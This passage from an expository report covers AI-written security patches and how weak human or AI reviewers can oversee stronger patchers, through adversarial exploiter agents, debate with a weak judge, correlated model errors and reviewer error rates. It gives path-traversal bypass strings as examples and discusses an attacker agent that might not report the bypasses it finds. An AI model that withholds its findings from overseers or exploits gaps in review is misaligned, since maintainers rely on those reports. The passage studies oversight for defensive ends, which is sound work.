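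Even a capable patcher can fail to find a flaw's root cause when it has no good fix to read. In their work on the repair agent Kumushi, Wang and colleagues looked at 24 flaws that another agent had failed to fix in ten attempts each. In nine of them, the agent never found or examined the code the developers had changed. An attacker who makes the same mistake would look for variants of the wrong flaw.

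### Counterexample-guided repair

Attacks can improve a fix as well as test it. Researchers who generate programs automatically use a method called counterexample-guided synthesis, in which one component proposes a program and another looks for an input that breaks it. For a security fix, let OK(f, x) again mean that fix f behaves correctly on input x, and let E be a list of inputs that the fix must handle:

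```
E = {the reported attack}
repeat:
    write a fix f such that OK(f, x) holds for every x in E
    search for an input x for which OK(f, x) fails
    if the search finds one, add it to E
until the search finds nothing
```

The file server's list starts with "../../passwords.txt". The patcher deletes every "../" once, so the attacker sends "....//....//passwords.txt", which that deletion turns back into "../../passwords.txt". The patcher then repeats the deletion until no "../" is left. If the server treats a name that starts with a slash as a complete address, the attacker can still ask for "/etc/passwd", which contains no "../". A sensible patcher then stops editing names and checks where the file really is.

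The loop shifts most of the testing from the patcher to the attacker. In the earlier example of ten candidate fixes and 65,536 possible inputs, each counterexample rules out at least the fix it broke. If one candidate is complete, the attacker can break at most nine, so E never holds more than ten inputs and the patcher never needs more than 100 runs. But the attacker's last search has to cover all 65,536 inputs before its failure to find a counterexample proves that the fix is complete.

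For real software, nobody can search every input, so the loop ends when the attacker stops searching. Iranmanesh and colleagues built such a system, P2Patch, and tested how good its fixes are.

### How P2Patch works

P2Patch uses two AI agents, an exploiter and a patcher. The researchers ran it on the 101 vulnerabilities whose official fixes they had also tested, 60 in Java projects and 41 in C or C++ projects. These covered 20 types of weakness, including path traversal and use-after-free. The agents received a description of the weakness and the suspect lines of code, but not the vulnerability's catalogue number, the official fix or any published exploit. They also could not search the web, but the underlying models may have seen some of the withheld material during training.

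The exploiter first has up to three attempts to write a PoC that works on the old program. If none works, the run ends without a fix. Otherwise the patcher changes the code until the PoC stops working. The exploiter then reads the change and tries to get past it. If a bypass works, the patcher has to revise the fix to block it, and every later version must block it too. After at most four rounds of attack, the system replays the earlier bypasses and checks that the fix hasn't broken anything that worked before.

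A separate program, rather than either agent, judges success. It runs each PoC and records whether the attack worked, the product blocked it, or the run was inconclusive, for example because of a timeout or a failed build. Without the inconclusive result, a patcher could seem to stop an attack by breaking the software so badly that the attack never ran. The system also undoes any change the exploiter makes to the product's code, since the exploiter could otherwise create the flaw it reports, and it stops the patcher from deleting PoCs.

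Scoring a fix on the same attacks that shaped it would tell the researchers little, so they used the PoCs they had written to test the official fixes, and kept these from both agents. These held-out exploits are of two kinds:

- **Exploits that the official fix blocks.** There are 324, with between one and 14 for each vulnerability. They test whether the AI-written fix covers the same routes as the developers' own.
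- **Exploits that the official fix misses.** There are 66, for the 40 vulnerabilities whose official fix left a gap. They test whether the AI-written fix goes further than the developers did.

### What the attacks achieved

In 41 of the 101 runs, the exploiter found a working bypass of a fix that had already stopped the first PoC, and it found 68 bypasses in total. A check that only replayed the PoC would have accepted all 41. The researchers call 41% an upper bound on the share of runs with different attacks, because they told the exploiter to find a new route but had no automatic check that each one was more than a respelling. The ten-line fix shows that a respelling can be enough to bypass a fix.

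The bypass rate did not fall as the rounds went on:

| Round | Runs that reached it | Runs with a new bypass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 41% |
| 2 | 41 | 37% |
| 3 | 15 | 53% |
| 4 | 8 | 50% |

The last two figures come from very few runs, and those runs probably involved the flaws that were hardest to repair, since a run reached the third round only if the exploiter had already broken two versions of the fix. Still, a fix revised after an attack is not obviously safer than a first attempt. Four runs produced a new bypass in the last round allowed, and a fifth round might have produced more.

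The researchers compared P2Patch with a single-pass system, in which the same model wrote one fix from the same description, without any exploits. Both used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. For each vulnerability they calculated the share of held-out exploits that the fix blocked, counting a missing fix as zero, and then averaged the shares:

| | Single pass | P2Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits that the official fix blocks | 78.1% | 84.7% |
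| Exploits that the official fix misses | 42.1% | 62.5% |
| Average cost per vulnerability | $0.45 | $2.09 |

The gain on the first kind came from few cases. P2Patch did better on 17 vulnerabilities, worse on three and the same on 81. Most of the improvement on both kinds came from the repeated attacks rather than from giving the patcher a first PoC. The attacks never lowered a score, and the first two rounds produced most of the benefit.

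The $2.09 covers writing the first PoC and the first fix, searching for bypasses, and all the further patching the bypasses required. Comparing it with the $0.45 therefore shows how much more a better fix costs, but can't show whether checking a fix is cheaper than writing one.

The held-out exploits also exposed weaknesses in other repair systems. LoopRepair, for example, had produced fixes for 30 of 40 vulnerabilities that all passed LoopRepair's own check, which replays a single crashing input. The researchers could score 39 of the vulnerabilities, and on those, only ten of LoopRepair's fixes blocked every exploit that the official fix blocks.

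### What the human reviewers accepted

Two people independently reviewed every fix that passed the automatic checks. They saw the change, the surrounding code and the results of the runs, but not which model or system wrote the fix. In the main experiment they accepted 98 fixes and rejected one. The other two runs were not reviewed because the exploiter failed to write a working PoC.

Of the 98 accepted fixes, 76 blocked every held-out exploit that the official fix blocks. The other 22, more than one in five, failed to block at least one of those exploits.

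Nobody asked the reviewers to look for incomplete fixes, so we can't conclude that they failed to recognise them. Their rubric covered accidental changes to what the program does, weakened or deleted security checks, changes to the build system, deleted or bypassed tests, and new security risks. It did not include checking whether another route to the reported flaw was still open. The reviewers also did not see the held-out exploits.

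When the researchers ran P2Patch with a different model, GPT-5.6-luna, the reviewers applied the same rubric and rejected 26 of 92 finished fixes, so reviewers using it evidently catch some bad fixes. But two careful people can follow the rubric exactly and still approve the ten-line fix if they don't notice that it breaks "manuals/../readme.txt".

The experiment did not test how many of the 22 the reviewers would have caught if the rubric had included a question about other routes. To answer it, they would have had to do variant analysis themselves, after an AI agent had already tried and stopped.

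### Debate with a weak judge

P2Patch suggests a way for a weak reviewer to oversee a strong patcher. The maintainer of the file server could not have thought of "....//", but can send it and see that the server returns the passwords. Checking a fix still takes knowledge and search, but if a second AI system supplies both by looking for bypasses, the maintainer only has to run what it finds.

The theory behind this is older than AI-written security fixes. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. The systems take turns making short statements. The judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins and the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

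They illustrate it with the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a far stronger program, is good. But if a second copy of AlphaZero replies and the two play to the end, the novice can count the score. One game between strong players is evidence about the first move, even though the full reason the move is good includes every game that could have followed.

The paper also gives a mathematical version. In a debate of two turns, the first player names x, the second answers with y, and a judge with limited computing time applies a test to both. With perfect play, the first player wins if there is an x that passes the test for every possible y. If x is a fix and y is an attack, the first player has the patcher's task of finding a fix that behaves correctly on every input. The judge only has to run the program. Longer debates can settle harder questions, up to those in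 a class called PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

In a small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. The agents could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent any, and Irving and colleagues say that debate works only if the agents cannot reveal false evidence. A PoC run by a neutral program meets this condition well, because the maintainer can see the result of sending a request even if the attacker lies about what it does.

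P2Patch's agents exchange programs and attacks instead of arguments, so it is not a debate in the full sense, as Iranmanesh and colleagues note. The agents also don't learn from winning or losing. In debate, training is supposed to make each player look for the other's mistakes, since a player that doesn't point them out loses. P2Patch instead relies on its exploiter to follow instructions. A maintainer who depends on a strong attacker has to trust it to report what it finds, unless its developers trained it with rewards for finding bypasses.

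Irving and colleagues present the mathematics as an analogy, and it assumes perfect play. A perfect attacker always finds a bypass if one exists, even among the 2^512 possible inputs of 64 bytes. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that the original theory could require the honest player to simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. They reduced this demand by designing debates that an honest player can win in a feasible number of steps, even against a dishonest player that uses far more. That helps when the honest player has a feasible way to work out the answer, but nobody has a feasible method that finds a bypass in every incomplete fix.

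### When the attacker finds nothing

A bypass is enough reason to reject a fix, but accepting a fix because an attacker found no bypass means relying on that attacker's skill. A small calculation shows how much the skill matters.

Suppose that 40 of 100 fixes are incomplete. An attacker that finds a bypass in half of those breaks 20 fixes and fails on the other 80, of which 20, or one in four, are incomplete. A better attacker that finds a bypass in nine out of ten incomplete fixes breaks 36 and fails on 64, of which only four, or one in 16, are incomplete. The maintainer sees the same "no bypass found" message whichever attacker was used.

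In P2Patch, the exploiter found no bypass for at least six of the 22 accepted but incomplete fixes. One was for Hutool, a Java library with a zip slip flaw like the one in plexus-utils. The first PoC led the patcher to repair a single route, and the loop ended when the exploiter found no way past that repair. The official fix blocks five of the held-out exploits, but four of them still worked against the accepted repair. The single-pass system, which had no PoC to steer it toward one route, blocked four of the five.

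An attacker that finds several bypasses can still miss one. In a run on Apache CXF, a Java framework for web services, the exploiter broke the fix in all four rounds and the patcher repaired it each time. The final fix still failed to stop one of the two held-out exploits that the official fix blocks.

Human experts wrote the held-out exploits, so in these cases they had found routes that the AI missed. A stronger attacker than Claude Haiku 4.5 would probably miss fewer. A maintainer could estimate how many routes an attacker misses by giving it old fixes known to be incomplete, such as the 2016 plexus-utils check, and counting how often it finds the gap. The estimate would be too optimistic if the model remembered the published answer, or if undiscovered gaps were harder to find than known ones.

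Even a working PoC doesn't always show whether a fix is complete. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation*, a 2026 paper, tested an agent that writes PoCs for vulnerable programs. Some of its PoCs also crashed the officially patched versions, almost three times as many as any competing agent produced. The paper gives two explanations: the fix was incomplete, or the PoC had found a different flaw that the fix wasn't meant to cover. Anyone can confirm the crash, but deciding which explanation is right requires understanding the root cause. A maintainer who mistakes a different flaw for an incomplete fix might reject a complete one, though they would still have learned about a real crash.

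### Shared blind spots

An attacker is most useful when it thinks of something the patcher did not. Two copies of one model have the same training, so they may overlook the same things. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis studied a related problem in *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), using five AI models and a set of programming exercises. Tests that the models wrote before any code detected about 25% of the faults in their programs. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14%, partly because the models repeated the code's mistakes in the tests' expected answers. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

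The effect may be weaker for attacks, because a person or model writing a test has to predict the correct output, whereas an attacker only has to cause visible damage. P2Patch's results also show that a model told to break a fix can think of inputs that the same model missed while writing it. Iranmanesh and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other models, and the share of runs with a bypass ranged from 31% to 47%, even though every exploiter was attacking fixes by its own model.

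Using a different model as the attacker should help, but perhaps less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that general-purpose chat models and systems built specially for making judgments also made correlated errors when they graded work.

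These studies measured answers to questions and grades, so they don't show how often two attackers miss the same bypass. Three attackers that each miss half of all bypasses would together miss one in eight if their misses were independent, but still half if they all missed the same ones.

### Damage that leaves no trace

Attacks, like fuzzed inputs, are easiest to confirm when they crash the program, so Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors. *The History Is the Detector* describes a system that also looks for flaws that don't necessarily cause a crash, such as path traversal. The system reported 2,933 possible flaws in 14 projects, and running the programs produced evidence for 644 of them. It records "not exploitable" separately from "could not be tested", because being unable to test a flaw is no reason to think the code is safe.

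P2Patch shows that people can often define what counts as damage even when nothing crashes, as with many of its Java vulnerabilities. For an archive flaw, a PoC can check whether a file has appeared outside the target folder. Writing that check takes some knowledge of the flaw, but once someone has written it, others can reuse it.

Some flaws are harder to define in this way. Suppose a program lets a team leader open a salary file. Whether that is an attack depends on who the organisation meant to have access, which the program's output doesn't show. A maintainer who knows its rules may judge this better than either AI system, but an attacker that doesn't know the rules may never report the case.

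Even if a successful attack would do visible damage, testers will miss the flaw if nobody tries the right path. In *Beyond the Patch*, Garware (2026) reconstructed an incomplete fix in PraisonAI, a framework for building AI agents. The fix left open a second path to the same protected operation, which PraisonAI's developers later treated as a separate vulnerability and closed.

### Attackers weaker than the patcher

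In each P2Patch experiment, the same model attacked and repaired its own work. GLM 5.2 found 102 bypasses and produced the most complete fixes of the four models, but this setup means its good results can't be credited to the attacker alone. Iranmanesh and colleagues also caution that the bypass rates reflect the whole process, not just the exploiter's skill.

The experiments therefore don't test a weak attacker against a strong patcher. A maintainer who distrusts the strongest models, or can't afford them, would face this situation when using an older model to attack fixes the strongest models wrote. The weaker model might still do well, because it needs only one working bypass and can try many times. But a stronger patcher would probably leave fewer of the obvious gaps that a weak attacker finds, so the fixes that survived would include some with subtler gaps the attacker couldn't find.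 A fair test would vary only the attacker and count how many of the known gaps each one found.

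## What a human reviewer needs to know

If an attacker finds no bypass, someone still has to decide whether to accept the fix, and that person usually reads the code. Careful reading can reveal errors that no test or attack has reached, but the reader has to know enough to see them. Three kinds of expertise help:

- Knowledge of the vulnerability class. Someone who knows path traversal distrusts any fix that edits file names, because attackers have found so many other ways to write a path.
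- Knowledge of the codebase, meaning this particular program. The maintainer of the file server knows that a second command, which sends previews of pictures, also opens files.
- Skill at imagining attacks. This is the ability to read "delete every '../'" and think of "....//".

People often have one kind of expertise without the others. The maintainer may have written every line of the server but never heard of path traversal. A security consultant may know dozens of path tricks without knowing that the preview command exists. Checking a fix could therefore require less of one kind of expertise than writing it, but just as much of another.

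### Expert review after the tests

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. In the final, AI systems from seven teams found and repaired flaws in open-source software without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)*, later gave the 63 flaws from the final to two simpler agents as a baseline. These were Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, which does little more than search the code and write a fix. Both agents received a working proof of concept and a crash report, and had three attempts at each flaw.

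A fix passed the automatic checks if the program still compiled, the proof-of-concept exploit no longer worked, and the functional tests succeeded. Two experts then judged whether the fixes that passed were correct.

| | Claude Code | MultiRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws with a fix that passed every automatic check | 53 | 57 |
| Of those, wrong on manual review | 20 (38%) | 26 (46%) |
| Cost of running the AI model | $119.53 | $221.69 |
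| Time for manual review | one person-week | one person-week |

Reviewing these fixes cost far more than writing them. A 40-hour week spread over 53 flaws is about 45 minutes each, and an expert's week costs much more than the $120 spent on writing the fixes. The difference reflects the low price of AI rather than the skill involved, but it means the expert's time limits how many fixes can be reviewed this way.

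The reviewers were among the paper's authors and belonged to Team Atlanta, whose system won the final. MultiRetrieval was one of that system's agents, so they had no obvious reason to be hard on it. They also had unusually good information. The organisers had planted most of the flaws, several organisers were co-authors of the paper, and the researchers had the challenges' source code and the competition's records. The paper doesn't list what the reviewers consulted for each fix, but they could have looked up where a planted flaw was and how the organisers had created it, which a maintainer with a new vulnerability report can't do.

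The study is evidence for both sides. Expert reviewers caught 46 bad fixes that had passed every automatic check. But these reviewers build repair systems for a living and could probably have written correct fixes themselves. The study did not test whether someone who couldn't write the fixes would have caught the same errors.

Zhang and colleagues sort the errors into five types. The last column of this table adds the knowledge that would have exposed each example.

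| Type of error | Example | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong root cause | For a loop that never ended, agents set a fixed limit on repetitions instead of correcting the loop | Codebase |
| Incomplete fix | A fix for the PDF library PDFBox tightened its XML reader but left out a critical security setting | Vulnerability class |
| Changed behaviour | A fix to an image library gave the wrong colours at edges, because each pixel's colour also depends on its neighbours | Codebase |
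| New bug | An extra `break` command meant that part of a program's encoding code could never run | General programming |
| Missing domain knowledge | Fixes to Wireshark, which displays network traffic, relied on the length that a packet claims to have | Codebase |

Only the PDFBox example depends mainly on knowledge of security. A larger set of fixes shows a similar pattern. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes a second trial on the same 63 flaws, with ten newer combinations of agent and model. The team reviewed all 630 fixes by hand, and a second person checked 456 of them. Even with the best combination, about 20% of the fixes that passed the automatic checks were wrong.

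The team counted 145 wrong fixes, some with more than one kind of error. Of these, 55 changed what the program normally does, 38 suppressed the crash without removing its cause, and 28 had a check that was too weak. Fifteen misused a function or data type, and 15 took an approach unsuited to the whole class of flaw. The reviewers disagreed about only four fixes, so specialists seem to mean much the same thing by "correct".

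The most common error was therefore a change in normal behaviour, as with PHP's `range()`. A maintainer with no security training may be well placed to notice such a change.

### Knowing the vulnerability class

The password manager company 1Password tested how much knowing what is wrong helps a patcher. Its *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, published in August 2026 and updated in October, covers six newly disclosed flaws in software such as Linux and Chrome, each of which needed changes in several places. The researchers asked two AI models, ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to fix the flaws, and varied what they told the models about the cause and the right repair. Some of that guidance was deliberately wrong.

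The models made 6,480 attempts. After dropping 400 in which a model seemed to have looked up the official fix, the researchers classified the remaining 6,080:

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Closed the flaw and kept intended behaviour | 26.0% |
| Closed the flaw but changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the models had only carefully checked guidance and fell to 15% when the guidance was wrong. The 15% may come from a more lenient count than the 31%. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique of the August version, quotes a "fix rate" from the original paper that fell from 65.0% with correct guidance to 15.2% with wrong guidance. If the 15% is that more lenient rate, the share of clean fixes with wrong guidance was below the 15% given in the post.

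Even with correct guidance, roughly what an expert in the vulnerability class would tell a patcher, more than two thirds of the models' fixes weren't clean. Applying the advice to a particular program seems to have been the harder part. The drop with wrong guidance matters to reviewers too, because a maintainer who misunderstands a flaw can misdirect the patcher and then judge the fix against the same misunderstanding.

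More than a third of the fixes that closed the flaw were also fragile, meaning they blocked the way to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. 1Password's example is Spring AI, a Java framework for building AI applications. Spring AI passed users' text to an expression evaluator, a component that runs short commands written as text, so an attacker could send it commands. Both models often escaped certain characters, which makes the evaluator treat them as ordinary text. This can stop the attack in the PoC, but another input might still get through. A correct fix replaces the evaluator with a restricted one that can't run dangerous commands.

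The models faced the same choice as whoever wrote the ten-line fix, which edited the file name but left the server able to open any file. In both cases, recognising the weakness takes less expertise than repairing it. A reviewer who has learned to ask whether a stranger's text still reaches something that can do damage can reject the fix that escapes characters without knowing how to build or configure a restricted evaluator.

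Rules like this have exceptions. A common piece of security advice is to allow a short list of safe things instead of blocking a list of dangerous ones. In Team Atlanta's trial, many agents followed this advice when they repaired a variant of a known flaw in Log4j2, a Java logging library. An attacker could make the library look up an object through a Java service called JNDI, and the agents restricted these lookups to an approved list of protocols. The reviewers marked the fixes wrong because the correct repair was to turn the lookups off entirely. A reviewer who knew only the general advice would probably have approved them.

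### How far to trust the 1Password figures

1Password's study gave the models default tool settings, cost limits and sometimes false information, to imitate the conditions developers might work under. After publication, critics objected that these constraints may have limited what the tools could produce, and 1Password accepts this criticism. The 26% is therefore a poor estimate of what a well-equipped agent can do. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* adds that the study left out newer models with stronger security skills, such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

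The grading may have been too lenient, so the true share of clean fixes in the experiment could be below 26%, even if better-equipped agents would have scored well above that. According to flyingpenguin, the two models graded the fixes themselves and agreed with the researchers' verdicts only 65.9% of the time. For the Chrome flaw, around 40% of the fixes with the right overall design had moved the vulnerability to another function instead of removing it, and the graders passed many of them as clean.

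Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, also faults the original paper for claiming that there was very little earlier work and for overlooking Meta's AutoPatchBench. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't affect the Spring AI example, which anyone can check in the published fixes.

1Password asked the companies behind the two models for advice. Anthropic recommended verifying fixes by running them instead of inspecting them, with domain experts as the final reviewers while models have their current abilities. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, the original paper by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, similarly calls for oversight by skilled engineers who know the codebase. Running a fix leaves the final reviewer less to work out by reading, but someone still has to choose which inputs to test. Neither recommendation helps a maintainer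 much if they have no expert to ask.

### Knowing the code

Wireshark shows how a fix can satisfy an expert in the vulnerability class and still be wrong. Suppose a network packet contains 40 bytes but is labeled as containing 4,000. A vulnerable program relies on the label and reads far past the end of the packet. The textbook repair is to compare the size of the read with the packet's length and refuse the read if it is too large.

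Many of the agents in Team Atlanta's trial kept using a function called `tvb_reported_length` in their fixes. This function returns the length stated in the packet, which the attacker controls. If a 40-byte packet states a length of 3,000 bytes, a check based on this function would still let the program try to read all 3,000. A reviewer who knows this class of flaw will look for a length check and find one, but also needs to know what this function returns to see the error.

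Checking this fix takes the same knowledge as writing it correctly, which is knowing what the function returns. A patcher who knew that would have used a different function, and a reviewer who doesn't know it has little reason to object. The reviewer has a small advantage because the function is already in the finished fix and takes only a minute to look up. But the program has many functions, and nothing in the fix shows that this is the one to look up.

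A finished fix helps a reviewer even less when the error is in code that the patcher didn't change. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the project Mongoose combined its source files into one large file, but the crash reports named the original files. Agents changed the files named in the reports and missed the combined one. A reviewer reading the changed lines would see a sensible repair and no sign of the copy in the combined file, but someone who worked on Mongoose every day might think of that copy at once.

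In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Zuoning Yin and colleagues studied repairs to large operating systems, including Linux and FreeBSD, and found that between 14.8% and 24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs discovered after release were incorrect. Developers who had never touched the files before wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes. The researchers concluded that the people who wrote and reviewed bad fixes usually knew too little about the code.

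The 27% supports that conclusion less than it appears to. If newcomers also wrote 27% of the correct fixes, unfamiliarity would make no difference. People who had worked on the files before wrote nearly three quarters of the bad fixes. Most of the bad fixes were also for ordinary bugs, where nobody is looking for a way around the fix.

Even the people who maintain the code can get a security fix wrong, as happened with Copy Fail, a recent Linux flaw and one of the six in 1Password's study. According to flyingpenguin, the kernel's maintainers made an off-by-one error in their first fix (a number was too large or too small by one) and corrected it in the next change. Of 783 AI-written fixes for Copy Fail, 248 contained the same error. The graders were told to treat the maintainers' first fix as correct, and they noticed the error in only 24 of the 248. A human reviewer who deferred to the maintainers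 in the same way could also have missed it.

Checking a fix seems to take about as much knowledge of the codebase as writing one, because the reviewer has to think about code that the patcher didn't change. But a maintainer often starts with more of this knowledge than an AI patcher. This advantage is smaller when the patcher can read the entire codebase in minutes, and it disappears when the maintainer has inherited the code.

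### Imagining attacks

Several experiments have measured how well people find vulnerabilities by reading code. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the average was a little over two. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report problems.

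Experience may have mattered so little because programmers can spend years learning about code in general without learning how attackers think or how this particular application works.

These reviewers had to search an entire program, whereas someone reviewing a security fix already knows roughly where the flaw is and what kind it is. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Larissa Braz and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment closer to that situation. In it, 146 participants reviewed code that failed to check its input safely. They were more likely to notice the flaw when the code made a possible attack visible. The researchers then told those who had missed it that a vulnerability was present. Many found it on a second look, but 60 of the 146 (about 41%) never did.

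The researchers chose this type of flaw partly because it is considered easy to detect and repair. Of the participants, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. A variant that a patch misses will usually be harder to see than this flaw, because the person who wrote the patch has already removed the obvious version.

In a later experiment, Braz and colleagues (2022) had 150 developers review code in three groups. One group simply reviewed the code, a second was asked to review it from a security perspective, and a third received the same request and a security checklist. According to *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches* (Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci, 2024), asking people to focus on security made them more likely to find the vulnerability, but adding the checklist did not significantly improve on that. Braz and colleagues estimate that the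 request alone made detection about eight times as likely.

So some reviewers who seem to lack expertise are only overlooking something, which is easy to correct. This also makes it harder to interpret reviews such as P2Patch's, where the rubric never mentioned other routes to the flaw. In the checklist experiment, even a list tailored to the code under review added little, which suggests that a weaker reviewer can't make up for not knowing the vulnerability class by borrowing an expert's list.

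Papotti and colleagues ran the experiment that most resembles the maintainer's task. Their 72 participants were computer science master's students with an hour and a half of training on vulnerabilities. For each of seven flaws in real Java projects, including a path traversal, the students saw the faulty line and several fixes written by automated repair tools. Every fix had passed the project's tests. The students had to label each fix correct, partially correct or wrong.

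The students recognised wrong fixes more easily than correct ones. They did not mistake partially correct fixes for correct ones, as the researchers had predicted they would. That is a good result for people with so little training, and some of the best evidence that judging a fix can take less training than writing one. But a reviewer who is suspicious of everything will also do well on wrong fixes and badly on correct ones. The tools also predated today's AI agents, so their mistakes may have been easier to see.

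In the second part of the experiment, the researchers told the students which tools specialised in security. One group received true information and the other false. Students then changed their answers significantly more often in favour of the supposed security tool, whether or not its fixes were correct. They had already examined the code, and the label added no information about it. This is a serious problem for overseeing a stronger patcher, because the reviewer usually knows that the patcher is stronger. A maintainer who doubts a fix from a system with an excellent reputation may be tempted to dismiss those doubts.

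Maintainers of real projects often decide whether to accept a security fix based on things that are easier to judge than security. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) studied 675 security-related changes that AI agents had proposed to open-source projects. Maintainers accepted 52.4% of them. An automated scanner found at least one new possible weakness in 15.4% of the proposals, and maintainers accepted many of those too. Some of those accepted changes may have been harmless, because the scanner matches suspicious patterns and can raise false alarms. When maintainers rejected a proposal, it was often because the discussion had gone quiet or tests were missing.

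Checking a fix and writing one differ most in how much they require imagining attacks, and the reviewer sometimes has the harder job. Anyone can confirm an attack that someone else has thought of, but ruling out every attack can take more imagination than writing the fix did. For example, a patcher can make the server check each file's real location without thinking of any of the ways an attacker might spell its path, but the reviewer has to consider how an attacker might get round that check.

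### Comparing writing with judging

None of these studies asked the same people both to write fixes and to judge them, so none directly measures how much less expertise judging takes. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) has the closest design. The plan is for programmers to repair vulnerable Python programs, sometimes by hand and sometimes with an AI assistant, and for hidden tests to then try attacks the programmers have not seen. The paper's review of earlier human studies of AI-assisted programming mentions no comparison of writing with judging.

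The June 2026 version reports results only from a pilot with eight PhD students. The main experiment, planned with 60 freelance developers, had not yet taken place. The pilot produced 16 handwritten and 16 AI-assisted submissions. Two of the handwritten fixes passed the functional tests but failed a security test, and none of the AI-assisted fixes did. The researchers expect the opposite in the main experiment, and with so few submissions the difference could easily be due to chance.

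The students' comments are more informative. They said they understood little about the databases and vulnerabilities involved, so they relied on the assistant and did little to verify its answers. Some noticed that changing a single line could make the visible tests pass. The students had basic to intermediate Python skills and were responsible for the final code, which puts them close to the position of the file server's maintainer.

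With a few changes, the same design could compare writing with judging. One group would write fixes for half of the flaws and judge finished fixes for the other half, and a second group would do the reverse. Nobody would do both tasks for the same flaw, because what they learned from the first would help them with the second. The researchers would use the hidden attacks to identify incomplete written fixes and to help prepare a mixture of complete and incomplete fixes for judging. If 30% of participants could write a complete fix for a flaw and 80% of similar participants could correctly judge a fix for it, this would suggest that judging takes less expertise. But the researchers would have to allow for guessing, because someone who guessed at random would judge about half of the fixes correctly and almost never write a complete one.

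## Weaker AI models as reviewers of stronger patchers

A maintainer who lacks the expertise to judge a fix can ask an AI model to review it. The reviewer gives only a verdict and its reasons, whereas an AI attacker has to produce a bypass that the maintainer can run. The reviewer may well be weaker than the patcher, either because the maintainer can't afford the strongest models or because people have had longer to study an older model and trust it more.

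A weaker model can oversee a stronger patcher only if it accepts complete fixes and rejects incomplete ones, with few enough mistakes for its verdict to be useful. Researchers have tested parts of this, but their studies of security fixes were not designed to pair weak reviewers with strong patchers. The studies designed around that pairing used other kinds of code.

### False acceptance and false rejection

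The false acceptance rate is the share of incomplete fixes that the reviewer accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of complete fixes that the reviewer rejects.

Suppose 60 of 100 fixes are complete and the reviewer is right about 80% of each kind. It accepts 48 of the 60 complete fixes and eight of the 40 incomplete ones. One accepted fix in seven is therefore incomplete, even though the reviewer is wrong only one time in five. In general, if b is the share of submitted fixes that are incomplete, a is the false acceptance rate and r is the false rejection rate, then:

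```
share of accepted fixes that are incomplete = b × a / (b × a + (1 − b) × (1 − r))
```

A stronger patcher writes fewer incomplete fixes, but the gaps it leaves are probably harder to see. Suppose 90 of its 100 fixes are complete and the same reviewer now catches only half of the incomplete ones. The reviewer accepts 72 complete fixes and five incomplete ones, so about one accepted fix in 15 is incomplete. The accepted fixes are safer than before, but mostly because the patcher is better, since only one fix in ten would have been incomplete without any review. The reviewer also rejects 23 fixes, 18 of which are complete. A maintainer who checks a few of the rejected fixes and finds nothing wrong may start to ignore the reviewer.

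Letting a patcher resubmit rejected fixes causes another problem. Suppose the patcher can't find the root cause of a flaw, so every fix it submits is incomplete. If the reviewer accepts 20% of incomplete fixes and judges each attempt independently, it has about a two-in-three chance of accepting at least one of the first five. A maintainer who sees only the final approval would not know about the earlier rejections, which were the best evidence that something was wrong.

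### Judges that can see a correct fix

In PatchEval, a benchmark from November 2025, Wei and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 to judge security fixes written by three models. The judges saw the developers' official fix and decided whether the AI-written one was equivalent. Their verdicts matched the results of running the PoC and the tests in about 76% to 81% of cases.

That agreement is less impressive than it sounds because most of the fixes were bad. Each patcher wrote fixes for 230 vulnerabilities, and only 43 to 52 passed. A reviewer that rejected every fix would have agreed with the tests 77% to 81% of the time. The published totals also imply that about half of the fixes the judges accepted had failed the PoC or the tests, and that each judge rejected more than half of the fixes that had passed.

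Some of the false acceptances happened because the judges couldn't run the code. In a fix to Grafana, a program that displays data in charts, the patcher used functions from a package it hadn't imported, so the program did not compile. A judge accepted the fix anyway because it judged the method for preventing the attack to be sound. Some of the false rejections were of valid fixes whose code differed from the official one.

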